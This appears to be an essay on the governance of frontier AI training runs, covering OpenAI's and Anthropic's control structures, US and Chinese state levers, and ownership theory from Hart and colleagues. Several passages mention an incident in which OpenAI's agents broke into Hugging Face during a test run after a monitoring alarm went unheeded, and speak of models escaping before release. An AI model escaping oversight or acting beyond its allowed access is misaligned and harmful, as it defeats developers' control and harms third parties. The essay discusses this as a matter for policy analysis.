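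Some of the protections for investors would also make an emergency stop harder. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres over several countries so that the American government couldn't seize them all, but then it couldn't switch them all off either. Owning shares gives influential people a reason to oppose nationalisation, but also a reason to oppose an expensive safety rule. Another of his suggestions might help. Several governments would hold keys to the data centres, and the machines would stop if enough governments withheld their signal. This is meant to protect investors' rights, but the governments could presumably also use it to stop a training run they feared.

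Bostrom calls the model very imperfect and concedes several weaknesses, but argues that the realistic alternatives are worse. The host government might refuse to export the best AI, so rivals would probably keep their own projects going. If there are several companies, one that turns down a harmful product may lose the business to another. If progress became very fast, ordinary rule-making would be too slow, so officials might have to work inside the company, and investors would then need still more reassurance.

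### Five days in November

Charitable control gives the votes to people who have a mission and don't answer to shareholders. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and until 2025 the nonprofit's directors controlled a for-profit subsidiary but had no duty to increase anyone's profits.

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main investor. Many of them held valuable shares in OpenAI, which was worth more than $80 billion. Five days after the dismissal Altman was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

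The directors had the legal right to act as they did, but they couldn't make several hundred engineers stay, and without those engineers there was little left to control. This is a serious problem for every scheme that reassigns votes but leaves the knowledge of how to train a model with people who own shares.

This is only one case, though, and the directors had taken the most drastic step available without explaining it to staff in detail. Employees would have much less reason to walk out if a board delayed one training run by six weeks. The crisis shows that a charity can fail to remove a popular chief executive, but it is weaker evidence of whether a charity could slow him down.

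Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks the attempt made OpenAI less safe, because the directors and researchers most worried about safety later left. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes Fried's paper with Idan Reiter, which compares OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave that company the rights permanently. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever tried such guardians in a profit-making business, too few to establish much of a pattern.

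OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' interests against those of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety decisions. The foundation also received about 26% of the shares in the restructuring, so its charitable budget grows with the company's value.

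Nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so although the Foundation's control is strong on paper, mostly the same people are supervising themselves. Fried says Altman selected the current board and that the new arrangement constrains directors no more than the old one did. He also suspects that OpenAI may ask the state attorneys general who approved the restructuring to loosen its terms if investors dislike them.

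A veto is useful only if the people who hold it hear about a decision before it is made. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a test run. Judgments like that take minutes, so a committee that meets every few weeks will usually hear about them afterwards.

### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before the crisis and designed a different structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is meant to have five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and that no trustee has a financial stake in it. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, is a trustee.

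The trust's single share lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Under the prospectus for the November share sale, the trust can also remove those directors, but it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It generally has no vote on other shareholder matters. To stop a run against management's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade or replace their four directors, who would then have to outvote the other three and give the order. That could work for a run due to start in two months, but it would not have helped during the three days when OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face.

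| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it appoints | All | Four of seven |
| Its own safety veto | Yes, through a committee | None in the prospectus |
| Power over the chief executive | Through the board | Through the board |
| Claim on profit | About 26% of shares at the restructuring | None |
| Overlap with the company's leaders | Nearly all its directors sit on the company's board | Trustees have no financial stake |

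The seven founders have the most say over the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use their special share, Financial Express reports, so any four of them control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. In an early version, the company also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If the public can take that warning as a promise, it is fairly encouraging.

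Critics have long doubted that the trust could defy the shareholders. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the share sale, says that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Fried, speaking in June before the prospectus was public, said that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. He likes this feature because trustees who fear dismissal won't go too far. The investors' power is the main weakness for anyone who wants the trust to stop a very profitable training run.

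The listing may have changed who can abolish the trust. If that takes a supermajority of the general shareholder vote, outside investors can no longer do it without the founders, and the founders can't do it alone. The prospectus also provides for the trust's special stock disappearing or passing to someone who doesn't share its mission. Directors would then still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, but the trust could no longer replace them if they didn't.

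Nobody has seen Anthropic's trust overrule management. According to a forum comment by Ewan Kingston, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board only on 14 April 2026, about two months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. They were in the majority when the company delayed its next model in November, but that doesn't show they caused the delay.

The people who bought shares in November have even less power. Anthropic and its founders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, roughly 5% of the company, counting all the stock it may still issue. That is about the size of the stake OpenAI considered giving the government. A private sale to business partners brought the total sold to more than $107 billion, and Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

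Delaware lets shareholders with $2 million worth of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue if the directors fail to balance profit against its public purpose. At that closing price, about 20,600 shares would be enough, which a safety charity could afford. But the law gives directors wide discretion, and a judge is more likely to ask whether they considered the public than whether they struck the right balance.

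Anthropic's spending commitments may restrain the trust more than its shareholders do. The Tech Portal reports that the company has promised about $895 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. That is roughly $8 billion every six weeks. Delaying a training run wouldn't waste all of that money, because the same chips can serve customers. Anthropic also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can afford to wait for a while. A pause of a year or two would be much harder because the trustees' power to replace the directors doesn't let them cancel the leases.

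## How much control do governments have already, and how could they take more?

A government can change what a developer does without owning a share in it. It buys the developer's models, licenses exports, approves power plants and holds secret information that the developer's engineers may want to use. Soft nationalisation is the gradual growth of state control by such means.

People who expect soft nationalisation think officials can get most of what they want with less intervention than full nationalisation. They disagree with the forecast that Washington will merge the leading companies into one secret project like the one that built the first atomic bombs. With computing power, for example, a government could start by asking who owns the large clusters of chips. It could later require permits to use them, then decide who gets the capacity, and buy the machines only if all that failed.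 It would probably want only some kinds of control, since a general who needs a model for cyber defence has little interest in who profits from a chatbot.

One objection is that the term covers too much. Car makers report defects to an agency and sell trucks to the army, but people don't usually call them half nationalised. A more serious objection is that a real takeover would face obstacles such as the price, lawsuits and the risk that the best researchers leave. These would deter a government in ordinary times, but one that believed a private company was about to build a machine able to overthrow it would probably find the money and change the law.

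### From reporting to ownership

The Cairo Review expects the United States to increase its control in stages. In the first, visibility, developers report incidents and large computing clusters, and agencies test their models. In the second, conditional permission, officials get access to frontier runs and a say over risky releases. In the third, operational integration, the companies do classified work in secure facilities, the military comes to depend on them, and the government directs some of their computing capacity. Ownership becomes a serious option only after a crisis or when the other methods have failed.

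Events haven't followed this order. By mid-2026, Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on cyber operations against China, which is operational integration, even though most of the reporting and testing was still voluntary.

The Cairo Review also lists four developments that could push Washington to take more control: a model with a widely recognised dangerous ability, a major training run or release that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, which the Cairo Review reads as an early sign of contingency planning.

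### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to a general power over industry. It lets the president make a company accept a contract needed for national defence and fill it ahead of other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and demand information. In 2023 Joe Biden used the act in an executive order that made developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

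A president could use the allocation power to send chips to a military training run, or perhaps to keep them from a dangerous one, though that would be a new use of the act and developers would challenge it in court. The act is weaker when the government wants a different product. Under Commerce Department rules, a company may turn down a priority order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could argue that it doesn't supply a Claude without safeguards. The act also protects companies from liability for damage from obeying an order under it, so it can weaken the lawsuits meant to make developers careful. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

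Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department has restricted advanced chips this way since 2022. In January 2025 it added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States can also count as exporting it to that employee's country, so a strict rule could keep many researchers away from their own models. Export controls couldn't stop an American company from training a model at home with American staff and selling it to Americans. They also generally exempt published technology, so a developer might escape them by publishing its weights.

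The government can use procurement to set conditions for its suppliers, such as how they guard model weights or which uses they must permit. A developer that doesn't need the money can refuse. Blacklisting is a stronger threat because the developer can also lose the business of other government suppliers.

US officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. That covers a model trained under a Pentagon contract, but not one that Anthropic trains for its own customers. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, since the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret no matter who works it out. Congress could pass a similar law for training methods. That might make the methods harder to steal, but it would keep them from outside evaluators, so fewer people would know enough to object to a dangerous run.

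Eminent domain is the power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, which normally means market value. The president also needs authority from Congress. In 1952, Harry Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no such authority. The Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expired in 1953. Other mobilisation laws let the government take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but a court would have to decide whether a data centre counts as a plant.

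At the closing price on its first day of trading, buying all of Anthropic would cost the federal government about $1.9 trillion, more than a quarter of what it spends in a year. This estimate assumes roughly 19.6 billion shares in total, since the 980 million sold in November were about 5% of the company. The government would also take on the company's $895 billion of spending commitments. It could buy the weights and the machines but couldn't force the researchers to stay.

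Restricting a company costs the Treasury far less than taking it over. American courts seldom order compensation for a rule that merely makes a business less valuable, so a president who wants a say over a model has a good financial reason to leave the company in private ownership. But officials who influence decisions this way may not be held responsible for the results. If they informally tell a developer to hurry and an accident follows, the developer can blame them, and the government may be immune from the victims' lawsuits.

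### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It later wanted the model to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. During the dispute in February 2026, Pentagon officials reportedly threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act but used procurement law instead.

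On 27 February and 3 March, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Contractors were supposed to stop using Claude immediately, even for payroll. But according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Hegseth also said that Anthropic would go on serving the Pentagon for up to six months, so the Pentagon could still use Claude in a war during that time.

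The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, though it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August a court in California ruled that one was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one.

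Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the model it supplies to the government, after deployment. The appeals court still upheld the designation, finding it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its model and decides during training what the model will refuse to do. On this reasoning, the right to train as it sees fit could be enough to make any developer a security risk.

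The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but said the law concerned what the company does, not why. The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation during the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war. The United States had begun fighting Iran within days of the dispute.

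Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon. He thinks a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The worry is reasonable because a model that refuses an order during an operation could get people killed. That would justify buying from another supplier, but it doesn't obviously justify telling a caterer that also supplies the army to stop using Claude.

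Seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might get it blacklisted. They also point out that Hegseth issued the formal determination four days after announcing the result, and that the Pentagon is still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for its cybersecurity capabilities.

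The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. While it stands, the current ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

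None of this stopped a training run. Two months after the appeals court's decision, investors bought Anthropic's shares at a valuation of about $1.6 trillion, so they evidently didn't think the company needed the Pentagon's business to survive. A smaller developer with mostly government customers might have given in.

### Fable 5 and the 30-day window

The government's action over Fable 5 in June affected many more people, because the model went offline worldwide for about 18 days. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected users. According to The Cairo Review, the government said it believed it knew a way around Fable 5's safeguards but provided no evidence or specifics. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions. Outsiders can't tell who was right, since the details remain classified or disputed.

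Taking a model offline protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it doesn't remove the weights or stop the developer from training a successor. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 also restricted who could use a finished model.

Trump's June executive order was supposed to make the government's relations with developers more regular. The administration withdrew a first version in late May and then issued a slightly different one. The order rejects any licensing system. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for 30 days before release, and officials test it under classified procedures that also protect the company's confidential information.

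A month may be enough to find a dangerous ability, but by then the training run is over and the developer has paid for it. It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe the government expects early access whatever the order says. Developers want the same government's help with chips, electricity, building permits and foreign markets, so few would risk refusing. The Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined its voluntary evaluations, but the page soon disappeared.

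Informal control over American releases could also reduce Washington's influence over which models the rest of the world uses, if enough foreign users switched to Chinese ones. A foreign bank that lost access to an American model for 18 days, without a public explanation, has reason to consider a Chinese model whose weights it can download and keep. The Cairo Review expects such disputes to make Chinese open models more attractive.

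### A task force with 120 days

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office as vice-chairs, and Hegseth as a member. The force includes a regulator, a major customer and the official who blacklisted Anthropic. Its members can share what they know about developers, but they could also use a safety rule to punish a company that had annoyed one of them.

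The force held its first meeting in mid-October. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that the force had set out a way to ensure companies carried out the September accord. The force also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* adds that the force set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement.

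The force has already told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Hindustan Times reports that the charter also proposes studying whether the law should require them to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Such reports could give officials information about training runs as well as releases, because a model can escape long before it is ready to sell. Representative Lori Trahan complains that the initiative has no durable strategy backed by Congress. Biden's order suggests that a president could require some reporting without a new law, although the next president could cancel that requirement, as Trump did.

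The force's recommendations are due in February 2027. The reporting rules are the only federal action so far that has come close to controlling a training run.

| Episode | What happened | Decision right affected | Effect on training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Developers had to report tests and large clusters | Inspect | Some information for officials, until Trump revoked it |
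| Pentagon dispute | Claude lost defence work | Direct its uses | None |
| Fable 5 | The model went offline for about 18 days | Release | None |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI offered a limited preview | Release | None |
| June order, 2026 | Developers may share models 30 days before release | Inspect, release | None, because the model is already finished |
| Super Intelligence Force | Developers were told to report incidents | Inspect | Possible, if an incident happens during training |

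### Steering in China

Chinese officials have more ways to influence private companies and are less constrained by courts, so they have less need to own them. The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering."

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. The rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so filing mainly controls release, as in the United States and Europe.

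Governments gain influence earlier by investing in developers and chip makers, and even a tiny stake can matter. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The American government owns about 10% of Intel but has no board seat.

The government's most direct influence over training is through computing power. State-owned companies build large computing centres, and the current five-year plan covers compute leasing, public purchases of computing services, and national monitoring and dispatch of capacity. Officials can favour developers that follow their priorities. They can also tell companies which chips to avoid, as regulators reportedly did with some Nvidia chips in 2025. A developer without enough chips can't scale up its training run, even if its directors want to.

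Chinese companies with at least three Communist Party members are supposed to have a party organisation, through which officials can make their wishes known without issuing an order. In early 2025 the authorities also reportedly told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, a restriction on developers' staff rather than their computers.

These powers may still not produce a frontier model. The Cairo Review argues that taking over a company could drive away the engineers, investors and customers that made it useful to the state. It expects Beijing to consider a takeover only in unusual conditions, such as a crisis over Taiwan, a leading developer that resists guidance, or an American breakthrough that leaves China dependent on companies it can't direct. Even then, officials would probably start with tighter licences, control of computing and direct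 instructions.

The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry, while American developers openly work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Each side still tends to see the other's companies as arms of the state. Chinese analysts point to the Pentagon dispute and to Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency, and American analysts point to Beijing's steering of Chinese companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the more teams mind a rival's success, the more risks they take. Governments that take more control of developers to feel safer may therefore make the race between the two countries more dangerous.

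### Training runs by public bodies

Some public bodies already train their own models. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus on the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's machines and released it with the centre in September 2025. They published the weights and the training code and documented the data, which lets anyone inspect the model but also means nobody can withdraw it.

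Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which released Falcon 180B in 2023. The institute trained the model on chips rented from Amazon's cloud division, so an American company could have stopped a training run that the state paid for.

A common estimate of the computation in a training run is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text the model trains on. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The table compares these runs with xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025 that Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

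| Model | Who trained it | Operations | Share of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.8% |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss public institutions | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

Both public runs are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. They show that public bodies can train a large model competently, but they provide little evidence of how a state would handle a dangerous one.

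Switzerland could afford a frontier run, but it doesn't have the machines. It trained its Apertus model on up to 4,096 chips. At 35% of their peak speed, which is fairly typical of large runs, those chips would need about 11 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. El Capitan, the American government's supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, has about 44,500 chips and would need about a year at the same efficiency, during which it couldn't run any weapons simulations.

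## What changes when the state runs the project itself?

The American government owns the El Capitan supercomputer, but a private company owned by the University of California, Bechtel and other partners manages the laboratory that houses it. A government that wanted its own frontier run could copy this arrangement, put the engineers on the public payroll, or leave the work to OpenAI under a strict contract. The choice wouldn't matter if a contract could cover every situation, because, as Hart (2003) explains in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, the government could then get whatever it wanted from a private firm without owning it. Real contracts have gaps, so it matters who has residual control, the right to decide what the contract leaves open.

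### Cutting costs and improving quality

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built a model of this choice and used it to ask whether private companies should run prisons. A manager can put effort e into finding ways to cut costs and effort i into finding ways to improve quality. Cost cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and the contract is too vague to forbid it. The other kind of effort raises quality by β(i), after subtracting any extra cost. The benefit to society, B, and the cost of the service, C, are then

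B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost if the manager has no new ideas. An ideal planner would count all benefits and costs, including the manager's effort, and maximise c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

A private contractor can cut costs without permission. It keeps all the savings and ignores the lost quality. It earns nothing from an improvement unless the government agrees to pay for it, in which case they split the gain equally.

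A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change. The official who gives it considers the lost quality, but the employee gets at most half of the gain, and less if someone else could carry out the idea. The fraction of the gain that depends on this particular employee is λ, which is 1 for someone irreplaceable and 0 for someone whom anybody could replace. Each of the three stops adding effort when these conditions hold:

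| Who chooses | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | ½λ[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | ½λβ′(i) = 1 |

The contractor puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into quality, while the public employee puts too little into both. Costs are therefore always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower.

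Suppose, with invented figures in millions of dollars, that c(e) = 8√e, β(i) = 8√i and λ = 1/2, and that each dollar saved reduces quality by 50 cents' worth.

| | Ideal planner | Private contractor | Public employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on cutting costs | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Costs saved | 16 | 32 | 4 |
| Quality lost | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Effort on improving quality | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Quality gained | 32 | 16 | 8 |
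| Total gain, less effort | 20 | 12 | 8.75 |

The contractor does better here, and would keep its advantage until each dollar saved reduced the value of quality by about 63 cents. Beyond that point, the public employee does better because the employee cuts costs less. If the public employee is irreplaceable, the threshold falls to 33 cents, because the employee then works as hard on quality as the contractor does.

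So in the model, public operation is better when cost cutting does a lot of damage and either quality improvements matter little or public employees have nearly as much reason to make them. Hart and colleagues favour private provision of rubbish collection and weapons production, and strongly favour public provision of foreign policy, the police and the armed forces. They also think the case for public prisons is reasonably good.

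### Is safety something a contract can specify?

A contract could require a developer to disconnect its test machines from the internet, store the weights on guarded hardware, run a list of named tests and wait 60 days before using a new model for research. An inspector could check all of this. A licence could contain the same terms. Hart and colleagues treat regulation as a kind of contract, so their argument applies to licensed developers as well as government suppliers.

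Judgement is harder to specify in a contract. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alarm in June, but the staff on call let the test run continue. A contract could require a stop after every alarm, but frequent false alarms would give the developer a reason to make the tool less sensitive. No contract can specify how hard a researcher should look for a flaw that would delay a launch, or establish whether next year's tests will check for the right things.

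Prison contracts have the same gap. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, most of which required a written procedure rather than a result. One contract in Tennessee put three government employees permanently inside the prison but specified little about when guards could use force or how good they had to be. At a detention centre in New Jersey, the operator, ESMOR, hired people who had previously guarded warehouses. When detainees rioted in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service had also failed to enforce clear terms, so a better contract would have solved only part of the problem.

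Some of a training run's safety therefore looks like the kind of quality in Hart and colleagues' model. AI may fit the case for public operation better than prisons do, because the model assumes that a cost cut never destroys more than it saves. Suppose that skipping a week of tests saves a developer $10 million but adds $30 million of expected harm. Officials running a public laboratory would refuse to skip the tests. A private owner would skip them or, if the government found out and had no power to forbid it, demand money to stop. If the two sides split the $20 million gain from stopping evenly, the owner would receive $10 million to replace the lost saving and another $10 million as its share of the gain. That is twice what the shortcut was worth, so the owner would have a reason to look for dangerous shortcuts.

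The model also favors private owners by assuming that the government pays the contractor for half of any gain in quality. Nobody pays an AI developer for a safety technique that protects strangers. If the contractor in the example got nothing for quality, public operation would become better once each dollar saved destroyed 11 cents of quality instead of 63. Competition doesn't fix this, because in the model it works when customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, and most of the people an escaped AI model could harm aren't customers.

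The strongest argument for private control is that quality improvements matter a great deal in AI. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, so a laboratory that cuts few corners but discovers little could be the worse choice. The argument for buying weapons from private suppliers is similar, because the government needs suppliers to invent and can test their products against written requirements. A government could test a finished AI model in the same way before buying it, but that would have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before any model was ready for delivery.

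Hart and colleagues base their case for state-run armed forces on timing. A government that suspects one of its generals of treason can dismiss the general at once, while a government that had hired a private army would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might be too late. State ownership of a training run would likewise let the government stop it early on suspicion alone. However, a law could give a regulator that power without changing the owner, and the regulator would then mainly lack the authority to give the engineers day-to-day orders.

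The government could also split the work. Hart compares a single contract to build and run a prison with separate contracts for each. A builder who will also run the prison has a reason to build it well, but also to install an electric fence and hire fewer guards, which may not be what the government wanted. Separate contracts work better when the building is easy to specify and the service isn't. Data centres are fairly easy to specify, so a government following this advice would buy the machines from one company and have someone else do the training. It would also have to keep the right to decide anything the training contract doesn't cover. If the operator gets that right, the government owns the building but lacks the control that makes ownership useful, as Hart and colleagues note about leased prisons.

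### Doubts about the theory

In the model, the government can see how much effort the manager makes and how much quality a cost cut destroys, even though it couldn't prove either in court. That is a bold assumption for frontier AI, which even its makers only partly understand. In *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered*, Schmitz traces two weaknesses of this literature to that assumption. The theory can't explain why the parties often fail to make a worthwhile change after someone has thought of it, and it implies that ownership stops mattering once they can write incentive contracts. When information is hidden, good ideas go to waste under both public and private ownership, but in different ways. For example, officials who can't tell a harmless saving from a dangerous one might refuse both, or approve both because they trust the director.

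*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* also questions the original explanation for why public employees try less hard, which is that the government can replace them. It instead blames soft budgets, meaning that an organisation that overspends can expect someone to cover the loss. If so, researchers at a state laboratory would try less hard than those at a private firm even if they were irreplaceable. Schmidt, in *The Costs and Benefits of Privatization*, adds that a government that owns a firm knows its costs too well to stick to a subsidy scheme designed to reward savings. If it sold the firm, it would know less about those costs and could keep to the scheme.

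Soft budgets, in which the state covers overspending, have mixed effects on safety. A director whose project can't go bankrupt has less reason to skip a week of tests. But a private developer that runs out of money has to stop training even if no inspector intervenes, while a state project may be able to continue. A ministry also can't credibly threaten to cut a careless laboratory's funding if it calls the project vital to national security.

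Mixed ownership might still work better than full private or full state ownership. Schmitz (2001), in *Partial Privatization and Incomplete Contracts*, finds that part-public ownership can reduce both the private owner's excessive cost cutting and the public manager's lack of interest in quality. That result depends on the public shareholder having real influence over management, so it offers little support for a passive 5% stake.

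McGaughey (2025) is the harshest critic of the claim that private contractors cut costs and innovate more than public employees. His World Inequality Lab working paper, *Is public ownership or privatisation better?*, calls the claim "evidence-free". He points out that contractors have employees too, and that a government can give its own staff the same authority, pay and job security. Fund managers vote most of the shares in large companies, which they bought with other people's money, so the people in control often don't receive the profit. A government that faces elections may care more about quality than a contractor without competitors.

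The point about employees is a good one, because the people who misread the June alarm at OpenAI were employees. But many AI researchers own shares in their employer, which civil servants can't. McGaughey also overstates the claims of the 1997 model he attacks. In that model, private quality can be higher or lower, and Hart and colleagues end up defending public prisons. They had only a little evidence. A Tennessee comparison found 214 injuries over 15 months at a private prison, against 21 and 51 at two public ones. State officials played this down because the prisons may have reported injuries differently, and Hart and colleagues admit that nobody had systematic data.

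McGaughey argues that private ownership works where people can get the land, capital or skills to start a rival business, and that public ownership works better where they can't. In his data from wealthy countries, public water, railways and electricity grids have lower bills and often better service. Frontier AI doesn't clearly fit either case, because very few organisations can pay for the chips but several of them compete fiercely. His measures of success, such as fares and internet speeds, also don't cover rare disasters. Inspection and accident records from public and private plants are more relevant to that risk.

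### What the government wants

Hart and colleagues' basic model assumes that the official in charge wants what is best for society. When they relax that assumption, a corrupt politician privatises too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a secure contract than a manager will pay for a job they could lose, whereas a politician who uses public jobs to win votes privatises too little. A federal AI project would have data centres to place in particular districts, so politicians would be tempted to use those jobs to win votes.

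They don't consider a government that wants military advantage. The shortcut discussed earlier saves $10 million and adds $30 million of expected harm. If officials think that having the model a week earlier is worth $50 million to the armed forces, they will approve the shortcut, because the total gain of $60 million exceeds the harm. A government can therefore have reason to hurry even without a profit motive. Even one that faithfully represents its citizens may leave harm to foreigners out of the calculation.

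A state can also hide its mistakes more easily. Hugging Face was free to announce the July break-in, and outside researchers could publish findings on it. If the agents had belonged to a defence laboratory, officials could have classified the logs, the model and the investigation. A 2009 presidential order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal a mistake or prevent embarrassment, but the public can hardly check whether they comply when it isn't allowed to see the documents.

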